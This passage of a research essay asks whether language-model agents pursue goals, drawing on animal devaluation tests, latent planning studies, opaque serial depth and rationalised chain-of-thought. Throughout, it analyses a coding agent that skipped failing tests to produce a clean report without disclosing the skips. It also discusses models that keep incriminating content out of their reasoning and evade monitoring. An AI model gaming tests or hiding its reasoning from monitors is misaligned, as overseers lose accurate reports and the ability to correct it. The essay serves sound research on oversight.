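Sensitivity to value isn't enough to show that behavior is goal-directed, because reflexes can have it too. Balleine and Dezfouli note that conditioned reflexes, unlike habits, often weaken after devaluation. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked, and it gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food again. The published data cover forty trials and show the full cycle twice.

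Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal might reasonably keep believing that an action works even if it succeeds only some of the time. This does not easily explain the cycle, because the pigeon resumed pecking, which lost it the food, after trials in which *not* pecking had brought food. More likely, the signal triggers pecking whenever food has recently followed it.

Heyes and Dickinson are more cautious about animals that fail the devaluation test. Rats that become thirsty don't work harder for sugar solution unless they have previously drunk it while thirsty. An experimenter who assumed that thirst alone would make them want it more would wrongly conclude that their behaviour wasn't intentional. The test therefore requires a manipulation that actually changes how much the animal wants the outcome.

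### The wasp at its burrow

The standard example of behaviour that only looks purposeful comes from a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the burrow, and then comes out to pull it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the nineteenth century, the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that he moved one wasp's cricket forty times and she inspected the burrow every time. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett later made the story famous as an example of mindless routine.

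Heyes and Dickinson's reasoning also applies to the wasp, though they don't discuss her. Evolution has adapted her behaviour to its usual surroundings, so it will look rational there whether or not she has any belief about what dragging a cricket achieves. Only her behaviour in unusual circumstances can show whether she has such a belief. The same difficulty should arise with an agent shaped by reinforcement, since its behaviour will look purposeful in the situations it was trained on.

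The story is weaker than its retellings suggest. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced its history in 2013 and found that writers had kept repeating it while leaving out evidence that didn't fit. Fabre had also tried the experiment on another colony, whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after he had moved it two or three times. Repeating the inspection may not be foolish either, because a cricket that has moved may be a sign that something else is nearby.

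Moving the cricket doesn't change the value of the outcome to the wasp or whether her actions bring it about, so it isn't the kind of test Heyes and Dickinson require. Another of Fabre's experiments comes closer. He removed the prey and egg from a burrow while a wasp was closing it, and she went in, came out and finished sealing the empty burrow. Sealing no longer protected anything, and she could have discovered this when she went inside, so the experiment is better evidence of a fixed routine, at least for sealing.

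### Goals pursued without awareness

Some psychologists have claimed that people, too, take up and pursue goals without knowing it. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues gave some students a word puzzle containing words such as "win" and "succeed", and gave others a puzzle with neutral words. The first group found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, students who had seen the success-related words more often kept working after a signal to stop. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had set off a goal of performing well.

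The finding has not held up well. Christine Harris and colleagues published two close replications in 2013, with 98 and 66 participants, and found no effect in either. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues still found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation across several hundred results, but if failed studies were left out of the literature, the average would be above zero even with no real effect. The meta-analysis also found a larger effect when people valued the goal, which favours Bargh's reading. Without that result, harder work after reading "succeed" could simply be a response that the word triggers.

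The failures are evidence against the claim that incidental words can give people a goal. They don't show that people must be aware of a goal they already have for it to guide their actions. The driver who stopped at red lights while thinking about a meeting is a better example of a goal guiding action without awareness than anything in these experiments.

### A devaluation test for a language model agent

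No published study appears to have run outcome devaluation on a language model agent. Schulz and Scheuber, who work in psychiatry, have designed one but haven't run it. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour comes from overly strong habits or from weak knowledge of what actions lead to. In their design, two identical copies of an agent learn by reward to give certain responses to certain cues, one trained briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback.

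The closest published test is by Momennejad and colleagues, who gave eight models available in 2023 written versions of experiments on human planning. In one, a lobby has two routes, one to a chest holding 10 dollars and one to a chest holding 50. The researchers then tell the model that the first chest now holds 100 dollars and ask which room to choose to make the most money. A model that answers correctly has combined the new amount with the route. But it has never been rewarded for choosing either room, so it has no habit to overcome, and the goal is given in the question. The models often failed at planning, but this is weak evidence about stronger recent ones.

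Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, comes closer to contingency degradation. The experiment used pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game. For one copy, that answer earned a reward with probability 0.9 and any other answer with probability 0.1, a contingency of 0.8. The other copy received the same rewards as the first whatever it answered, a contingency of zero. Over eight pairs, the first copies gave the answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and the second copies in 634. Ordinary reinforcement could have produced this drop without any record of what the answer brought about, because opening with B carried a small penalty and training adjusted the weights after every eight plays. The drop is therefore not clear evidence of sensitivity to the contingency. Schulz was mainly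 interested in later learning, and the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned a new task faster.

Other work uses the same vocabulary or part of the same method. *AgentHabit* (2026) uses "habit" for any tendency that recurs across an agent's tasks, which could include steady pursuit of a goal. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes varying what completing a task is worth to a model, but the aim is to see whether the model breaks rules more often. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often a model repeats a measurement, but acknowledges that this doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour, because models can get stuck in loops. It is also unclear whether the grid-world agent studied by Arghal and colleagues is acting habitually or deliberately when it collects a key it has no use for.

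Reinforcement learning can give a network either stored responses or something that works like a planner, so a model's training method doesn't show whether it acts from habit or pursues a goal. Schulz and Scheuber cite evidence that GPT-3 showed signs of model-based planning in a text-based choice task, while *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports signals of a standard model-free method inside Llama.

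A test could distinguish habit from goal pursuit by changing only what an outcome is worth. An agent supplies a simulated workshop, using one command to fetch copper and another to fetch tin, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8. Both metals sell for 10 credits, and training rewards the agent for credits earned. In a separate session, with both commands disabled, two copies of the agent each receive some of both metals to sell. Copper now earns nothing for the first copy, and tin earns nothing for the second. The record of these sales stays in each copy's context. Both commands then return, but the software no longer shows what they bring, and the weights stay fixed. If the agent fetches metal for the credits, the first copy should switch to tin and the second to copper. If fetching is a habit, the sales should not affect which metal each copy fetches.

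Experimenters need to make two checks before attributing a failure to habit. The agent must still know which command brings which metal, and when it has both to sell, it must offer the one that pays. The second check has to use the agent's choices rather than its stated preferences, since models often fail to work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Experimenters could add a degradation test, in which prices stay the same but copper arrives just as often when the agent doesn't fetch it. An investigator could apply the same logic to the agent that skipped the tests by making its clean report worthless.

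The main confound is that a model may read the change as an instruction. "Copper is now worthless" is in effect a request to stop bringing copper, and developers train models to follow requests. An agent that complied would still have to know which command fetches copper, so the result would be evidence for the belief that Heyes and Dickinson require. It would be poor evidence for the desire, because the agent might have stopped without caring about credits. A sales record is less like an instruction than that sentence is, but a model can still infer from it that it should stop bringing copper. A useful control would give the agent the same record from a different workshop, where the agent never sells anything. An agent that responds to its own earnings should ignore those prices, while one that responds to any bad news about copper should still switch.

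Schulz and Scheuber discuss a broader version of this problem, in which a model simply continues a story whose ending it knows from its training text. To show how serious this can be, they re-examine a study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about trauma and less anxious after a relaxation exercise. When asked what a person would score after reading the same texts, three models from other companies predicted the direction and size of both changes. Textbooks also describe devaluation experiments, so a model may know how those turn out too. For a trained agent, Schulz and Scheuber propose a comparison with a "told copy", which is the same model before training, with the training history described in its context. If the told copy behaves the same way, the result doesn't show that training produced anything beyond what a description could. Researchers must first check on a separate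 task that the told copy can use such a description.

Obedience can also make an agent look habitual. If the original prompt says "fetch copper", an agent that keeps fetching it after the price collapses may just be following orders, so the prompt should ask only for credits. Even then, the test examines a goal that the user supplied. To find a goal that training instilled, experimenters would have to leave credits out of the prompt too, and change what copper earns through further training that covers only selling. That training could also alter the fetching response directly, so they would also need a control copy of the agent, trained in the same way on the price of something it never fetches.

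## Planning that leaves no visible reasoning

A devaluation test can't show whether an agent weighed anything before acting, and neither can the agent's log when reasoning is switched off. If any planning led to the skipped tests, it happened outside the text, either in the network's activations during the run or earlier, in training.

### Planning done in advance

Chess offers the clearest example of planning that happens in training. An ordinary chess engine plans at run time, trying out sequences of moves and replies and playing the move that leads to the best positions it finds. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one such engine, Stockfish, to evaluate moves in positions from ten million games, and trained a network to predict the evaluations. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and a short program plays the move with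 the highest estimate. The system never tries out the opponent's replies, yet it reached a rating of 2895 against people playing online blitz, which is grandmaster strength.

Stockfish did the searching, and the network's weights store the results in compressed form, much as a model-free rat stores a value for pressing a lever. Most positions in the middle of a game are new, so the network has to generalise to them rather than look them up in a stored list. But in a completely won position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning near 100 per cent, and the system may shuffle its pieces instead of finishing the game because it carries no plan from one move to the next.

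We therefore can't tell from strong play, or from the absence of a search program, whether the planning happened in training or at run time. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, cite a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues that found look-ahead inside the chess network of the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network represents moves it would play later in the same line, and interfering with these representations worsens its choice of the next move.

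The DeepMind system also compares the legal moves, at least in a minimal sense, without planning a sequence of moves at run time.

### Two conditions for latent planning

The best-known evidence that language models plan at run time is a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote that line, its activations contained a feature for "rabbit", meaning a pattern of activity that tends to occur with that concept. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Earlier studies had mostly shown only that researchers could predict a model's later words from its activations.

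Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this result into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning).

2. It also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare the way for it (backward planning).

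The first condition requires more than being able to predict later tokens from a model's activations. Suppose a model only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, could predict many of its later tokens, although producing them takes no planning. The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may form at the word "Texas" and later cause the model to write "Austin", but the model would have written "is" between them regardless of what the capital was.

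Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses the choice between "a" and "an". The natural way to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" is with "an accountant", and to write "an" instead of the more common "a", a model must already represent something about the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, but this proves little, because a model that always writes "a" would do as well. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and the largest got more than 80 per cent of them.

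To test whether a representation of the upcoming noun caused the choice of article, the researchers looked for features representing nouns such as "accountant" that were active at the word "is". Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the two middle-sized models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not produce this improvement.

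When Hanna and Ameisen altered the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. A good part of the "accountant" feature's influence must therefore pass through intermediate features that promote one article or the other, rather than simply raising the score of "an" by association. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word and begin to spell it, but that is harder to believe of another of their tasks, in which five dogs become one and the model has to write "there is 1" rather than "there are 1". Smaller models could do the subtraction but still chose the wrong verb.

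The result is convincing, but the plan covers only one noun and the article before it. Rhyming couplets need longer plans, and the same models did poorly on them. The 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme for about 60 per cent of the first lines it received. Hanna and Ameisen then damped the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40 per cent of cases, which satisfies the first condition. The second condition failed, because the words written under this steering did not make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words did. In most couplets, the model seems to start the second line with its last word largely unplanned and to look back for the sound only when the line is nearly over. In a few couplets, features for one particular word, such as "night", were active before the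 model wrote "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is so weak in these models because of how they are pre-trained. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each word of a human text given the correct words before it, so a model that fails to predict "an" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model has to continue from its earlier mistakes, so training favors planning more strongly. Companies train their agents with reinforcement learning, so small models may be a poor guide to how much those agents plan.

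### Where plans sit and how many steps they have

Ma and Rui studied where in the text a model holds its plan for a rhyme, using three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a probe could often predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line began. But in ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

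Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme often in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it did so in 63 per cent of completions at the most effective layer. Five attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, were mostly responsible for carrying the rhyme to the line break. The other models, including a Llama model more than twice the size, kept using the last word of the first line throughout. Their activations at the line break contained the rhyme, but the models made almost no use of it there. Even the Gemma result bears only on the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because Ma and Rui measured which rhyme the model produced, not whether the words before it had prepared for it.

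*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps a model can plan in a single forward pass. It uses star-shaped graphs, in which several arms of equal length run out from a centre. The prompt lists the connections and names the node at the tip of one arm, and the model must immediately give the first node on that arm. All the arms look alike from the centre, so the model can do better than guessing only by tracing connections. The researchers examined the attention of a small network, which seemed to trace the connections backwards from the tip.

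Each model trained on arms of one length and received feedback only on its final answer. A tiny network trained from scratch learned to plan three steps. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned to plan five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 planned seven with reasoning switched off and only worked examples in its prompt. The test is lenient, since a model passes at a given length if it does detectably better than chance.

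The models seem to have trouble discovering the method rather than carrying it out. Those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but those trained on five steps could then solve some problems with up to eight. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained small networks to solve problems of at least fifteen steps by mixing short problems with long ones. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught models to write out the backward trace, the models solved twenty-step problems after only twenty training updates. An agent trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as commercial agents presumably are, may therefore be able to plan more steps without visible reasoning than the five-step ceiling suggests.

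### How long a task models manage in silence

Rhymes and star graphs are artificial, so researchers have also measured hidden reasoning by how long people take to solve the same problems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises *Think Fast*, a 2026 study they carried out with a larger group. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person needs for each problem. A model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

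GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and on that trend it would reach about seven minutes by 2028. Some of the human times are themselves estimates by an AI model, and some questions test recall more than reasoning. But forcing a model to answer at once may be so unlike its training that it performs below its ability.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has probably already passed the figure for 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to the same study, estimates its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Developers can't switch off Astra's reasoning, but it wrote none when it was set to low effort and told to answer immediately. It did better than GPT-5.5 on most of the problem sets, and scored 100 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.5,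 on a task that requires following a chain of up to ten look-ups.

The estimate is rough because the problems were too easy. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the problem sets, so the fitted curve was nearly flat. For short answers, it put the 50 per cent point at two and a half hours and the 80 per cent point at one minute. To correct this, the researchers added ten imaginary problem sets that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The 50 per cent point then fell to about 19 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption. The researchers replied that Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, and that a silent horizon of 32 hours would be very surprising. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, using mathematics alone. The interval for GPT-5.5's horizon is also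 wide, from under a minute to about an hour, so the improvement on individual tasks is firmer evidence of progress than the gap between the two horizons.

The follow-up also found that adding text that carries no information about the problem can help. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent when the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. The numbers gave the network more positions at which to compute.

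Ward and colleagues think that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, or which of several visible options to take, but they doubt it is enough for complex long-term scheming. Choosing between skipping three tests and repairing the program is clearly one of the simpler decisions. But a horizon measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, and doesn't show that any particular agent did that reasoning.

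### Opaque serial depth

Horizons could keep growing, so it is useful to know whether a network's design limits how much it can work out without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, a system can carry out without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token.

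Only steps that depend on earlier results add to the depth. Adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. In general, adding *n* numbers contributes about log₂ *n* to the depth. A transformer, the standard design for language models, does many computations in parallel but has only a few dozen to about a hundred layers. When it produces a later token, it can use activations from earlier tokens, but no result from a high layer can return to a low one unless the model writes it down. The extra positions in the counting experiment therefore let Astra do more work in parallel but did not allow a longer chain of dependent steps.

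Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, with *L* layers, activations of width *d* and a text of *S* tokens. Rounding logarithms up, it is:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

The table applies the formula to an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, and then changes one thing at a time.

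| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) | 4,920 |
| Twice the width | 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) | 5,160 |
| Twice the layers | 120 × (48 + 17 + 17) | 9,840 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |

In the last row, the model feeds its activations back into itself a thousand times without turning them into words. Some experimental designs do this, which removes the limit that writing imposes. Ordinary growth in models adds much less depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. They report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

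Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely held conjectures in computer science are true, no shallow circuit can solve some planning problems, including a general form of planning under uncertainty. A standard transformer therefore can't do unlimited planning in one pass. Planning five or eight steps on a star graph, or comparing two ways to turn a test report green, is far below that limit. An agent could also plan a little without writing anything, act, and plan again from the result, because its commands are text and carry information forward. The measure counts this text as readable even where training has made a model's reasoning hard to follow, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that a reader could reconstruct the plan.

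### When the writing comes after the choice

Written reasoning doesn't prove that an agent deliberated, either. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, but it can also be a rationalisation, which is an argument the model writes for an answer it has already reached.

Three studies from 2025 show that this happens. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued for each answer, which suggests that it leaned towards "yes" before it began to argue. The rate was 13 per cent in GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39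 per cent. A model can leave out an influence without arguing for a fixed conclusion, though. Lindsey and colleagues came closest to observing a rationalisation as it formed. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a suggested answer, and traced how the model worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate figure that would lead there.

On harder problems, the written steps help the model reach its answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to read a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an odd or an even number of times in a list. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit in writing, and then its accuracy jumped to 97 per cent. The models also did little better than chance when they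 had to answer without reasoning, which suggests that the probe's earlier failure was not just due to the probe being too weak.

The probe could often detect the answer to common-sense and general-knowledge questions within the first few tokens. These early signals were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to reply directly, so they seem closer to a first guess than a finished plan. Still, when the signal was strong, the reasoning was often unnecessary. Qwen3-32B could skip it on 16 per cent of common-sense and 12 per cent of general-knowledge questions, with almost no loss of accuracy across all twelve tasks.

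Written reasoning is therefore more likely to be a rationalisation when the model could have done the task without it. If so, as models become able to plan further without writing anything down, they will be able to make more decisions before they write their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI bases its concern largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring. An agent that rationalises may still have acted for a reason, like a blitz chess player who misreports why she made a move, but a reader would have to look for that reason outside the written reasoning.

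### Weighing means and weighing ends

Plenty of today's agents act without written reasoning, but it is much less clear that they act without comparing options anywhere. The closest evidence comes from Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, who trained small models to find a path through a graph. Each graph contained two correct paths and one decoy. The researchers compressed the model's activations before it answered into a short code, and measured how much this code revealed about the path the model didn't take. They used mutual information, which is zero when two things are unrelated and rises as each becomes a better guide to the other:

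I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

On short paths, for models trained in the usual way, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths the ratio fell to 1.45. The models had therefore represented an alternative that they didn't choose. The study doesn't test whether they weighed the two paths, which would also require something about each path to affect the choice. A network that works out which nodes connect to the goal might leave traces of both paths without comparing them. What much larger models achieve in a single pass suggests they could compare a few options without writing out any reasoning, but no study described here shows a deployed agent doing so.

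In all of these experiments, the prompt sets the goal (the noun, the rhyme, the tip of the arm or the question to answer) and the model finds a way to reach it. A model could trace eight steps back from a target without representing whether the target is worth reaching, so latent planning is compatible with acting without questioning the goal. Agents that carry out other people's requests may well usually act this way, though nobody appears to have measured how often they do question the goal.

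The agent that skipped the tests may have searched internally for the shortest route to a report with no failures and found the skip marker. Or it may have compared the marker with repairing the program and preferred the marker because it took fewer steps. In both cases, its goal was already a report with no failures. It would have deliberated about what to pursue only if it had also weighed that goal against the goal of a working program.

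## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

When we say that the test-skipping agent was aiming at a report with no failures, we attribute a goal to it. We can defend the attribution by showing that it makes sense of what the agent did, without settling what happened in its activations. Daniel Dennett developed this approach in writings that began in 1971 with the example of a chess computer.

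### Three ways to predict a machine

Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move in three ways. She can take the *physical stance* and calculate what the machine will do from the laws of physics and the state of every circuit. This method applies to anything, but she would never finish the calculation in time. She can take the *design stance*, which means assuming that the machine works as its designers intended and predicting the move from its program, much as people expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set without knowing what is inside it. Or she can take the *intentional stance*, treating the computer as a player that wants to win and knows the position, and predict that it will make the best move. She can do this without having seen the program, but if the machine has a faulty chip, she will have to use one of the other stances.

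Dennett's procedure for the intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.

2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.

3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.

4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

After the coding agent first runs the suite, the output is in its context, so it ought to believe that three tests fail. The developer has asked for a passing suite, so it ought to want one. A rational agent with this belief and desire would open the failing tests and the code they check, change something, and run the suite again, and the agent did all of that. But most people using the stance would also have predicted a repair to the program. They would have predicted nearly every command correctly but not the edit that mattered, and would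 then have to revise the beliefs or desires they had attributed to the agent.

### When a useful description is also true

People can use the intentional stance without believing that chess computers want anything, but Dennett made a stronger claim. In 1981 he wrote that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and critics asked whether he took beliefs to be real or only useful fictions. He answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list.

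His illustration was a set of pictures, each made of 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, with varying amounts of random error. A complete list of the dots takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, stating the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, is much shorter. With a quarter of the dots wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits plus the rule. With half of them wrong, the rule saves nothing and the pattern has gone. Attributing a goal can shorten a description of behaviour in the same way. A commuter who wants to catch the 8.15 may walk, run or take a taxi, and some of what she does on the way won't fit the goal. The attribution still captures the fact that she would have found another route if the road had been closed, which a list of her movements leaves out.

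Interpretationists don't just recommend a strategy; they say what having a belief or a desire consists in. Donald Davidson and David Lewis each imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a person's language or attitudes and has to work out both at once. Davidson's interpreter observes which sentences the person accepts in which circumstances, and assumes that she is mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson held that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn this way is all there is to what she believes and means. Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about the person and asked which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of her behaviour. He also required her inner states to play the right causal roles, so for him behaviour alone did not settle what she believed and desired. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries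 or Like Librarians?*, state the version that people now apply to language models, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well.

None of this requires deliberation. In the last step of Dennett's procedure, the predictor works out what it would be rational for the system to do, but the system need not work this out itself. The blitz player wants to win and believes that the knight is undefended, whether or not she considered any other move. Davidson insisted that a reason must cause the action it explains, which is why the climber's loosening grip troubled him, but a desire can cause an action without the agent comparing options. If an agent writes out its reasoning, an interpretationist treats the text as more behaviour to explain. The text may count for or against attributing a goal, and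 a run without it offers less evidence.

### The argument for goals in language models

Applied to language models, interpretationism gives a short argument:

1. If attributing goals and beliefs to a system explains its behaviour well, and better than the alternatives do, then the system has those goals.

2. Attributing goals and beliefs explains the behaviour of some language models well, and better than the alternatives do.

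3. So some language models have goals.

Someone who isn't an interpretationist can still take this argument seriously. If she gives the philosophical premise a 40 per cent chance of being true, and thinks the claim about behaviour is 60 per cent likely whether or not that premise is true, she should give the conclusion at least a 24 per cent chance. The chance could be higher because models might have goals on other theories too. For instance, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires even on Jerry Fodor's theory, which requires sentences in an inner language of thought, because the agents' language of thought is English.

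Lederman and Mahowald use an unusual kind of evidence to defend the claim about behaviour against the alternative that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no aims of its own. They first defend this alternative against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. A simple program that swaps names could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence would be false but meaningful, and its meaning would come from the original human sentence.

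The library view has more trouble explaining new names for new things. Suppose that a model writes a short program, names it Quillback, and later reports a bug in Quillback. The name can't have inherited its reference from the training text, because nobody had used it for that program before. Its reference is easy to explain if the model intended to name the program. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the library view can explain such cases only by becoming more complicated and less predictive, and that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should therefore count them as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. However, an intention to use a name consistently is much more limited than an aim that organises a whole coding run.

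Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more doubtful that models have goals than that they have beliefs. They argue that models have internal representations of the world. In one of their examples, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves encoded the board position, and probes could read each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they see the crucial question as whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find ChatGPT's behaviour in games suggestive but the data as a whole inconclusive.

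In the manuscript *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman then asked which desires such a system has. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman attribute desires to the model as it runs in a particular conversation. On this account, the model wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, which are the values developers try to instil, and it also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. The attribution is justified because it predicts a great deal of behaviour accurately and is simple enough to use. But it predicts the coding agent's behaviour badly, since an honest agent would have mentioned the skips and a helpful one would probably have repaired the program. One bad prediction doesn't refute an attribution that covers so much behaviour, but it shows that we can't assume the general account applies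 to a given run.

### How well such attributions predict

Researchers can measure whether beliefs help to predict a model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether another player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to order a test or take a bet.

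If a model acts on a belief, one number for each case, its degree of belief *z*, should predict all 16 outputs. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder used this rule:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

α and β are specific to the question and stay the same for every case. If α is 1.4 and β is 2, a model that is 60 per cent sure that a patient has the disease will order the test about 90 per cent of the time, and a model that is 20 per cent sure will order it about 20 per cent of the time.

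For the most capable models, a value of *z* inferred from either the probabilities or the decisions predicted the other. The predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions, so one degree of belief was enough.

This is good evidence for attributing beliefs to strong models, at least in decisions of this kind. It is much weaker evidence for attributing desires, because many of the prompts stated the stakes, such as how bad it would be to miss a case or the odds on a bet. A model that follows such instructions may have no preference of its own about the outcome.

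*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies for resisting claims that language models have mental states. One is to show that the behaviour breaks down when the situation changes slightly. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that objection for the best models but strengthen it for the others. The other is to explain where the behaviour came from, for example training on human text, so that we no longer need beliefs and desires to explain it.

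Murray Shanahan's warning in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) belongs to this second kind. Shanahan points out that it is harmless to say a phone thinks its owner is in the car park, because nobody takes this seriously enough to reason with the phone. But language models are so fluent that people forget such talk is shorthand. When someone asks a bare model which country lies south of Rwanda, it predicts which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan denies that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow is the same as knowing where Burundi is. He accepts that it makes sense to ask whether a whole system built around a model has beliefs, but thinks a simple question-answering system has none, because it cannot check its words against anything outside its text.

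A coding agent is better placed, because it can expect a test to pass, run it, and change course if it fails. Still, Shanahan is right that fluent language makes people careless about attributing mental states, and people also do this when no language is involved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites the film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. So the fact that people find it natural to describe an agent as trying to do something is weak support for that description. The test is whether the description predicts the agent's behaviour better than a description of its design does.

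### Thermostats and lookup tables

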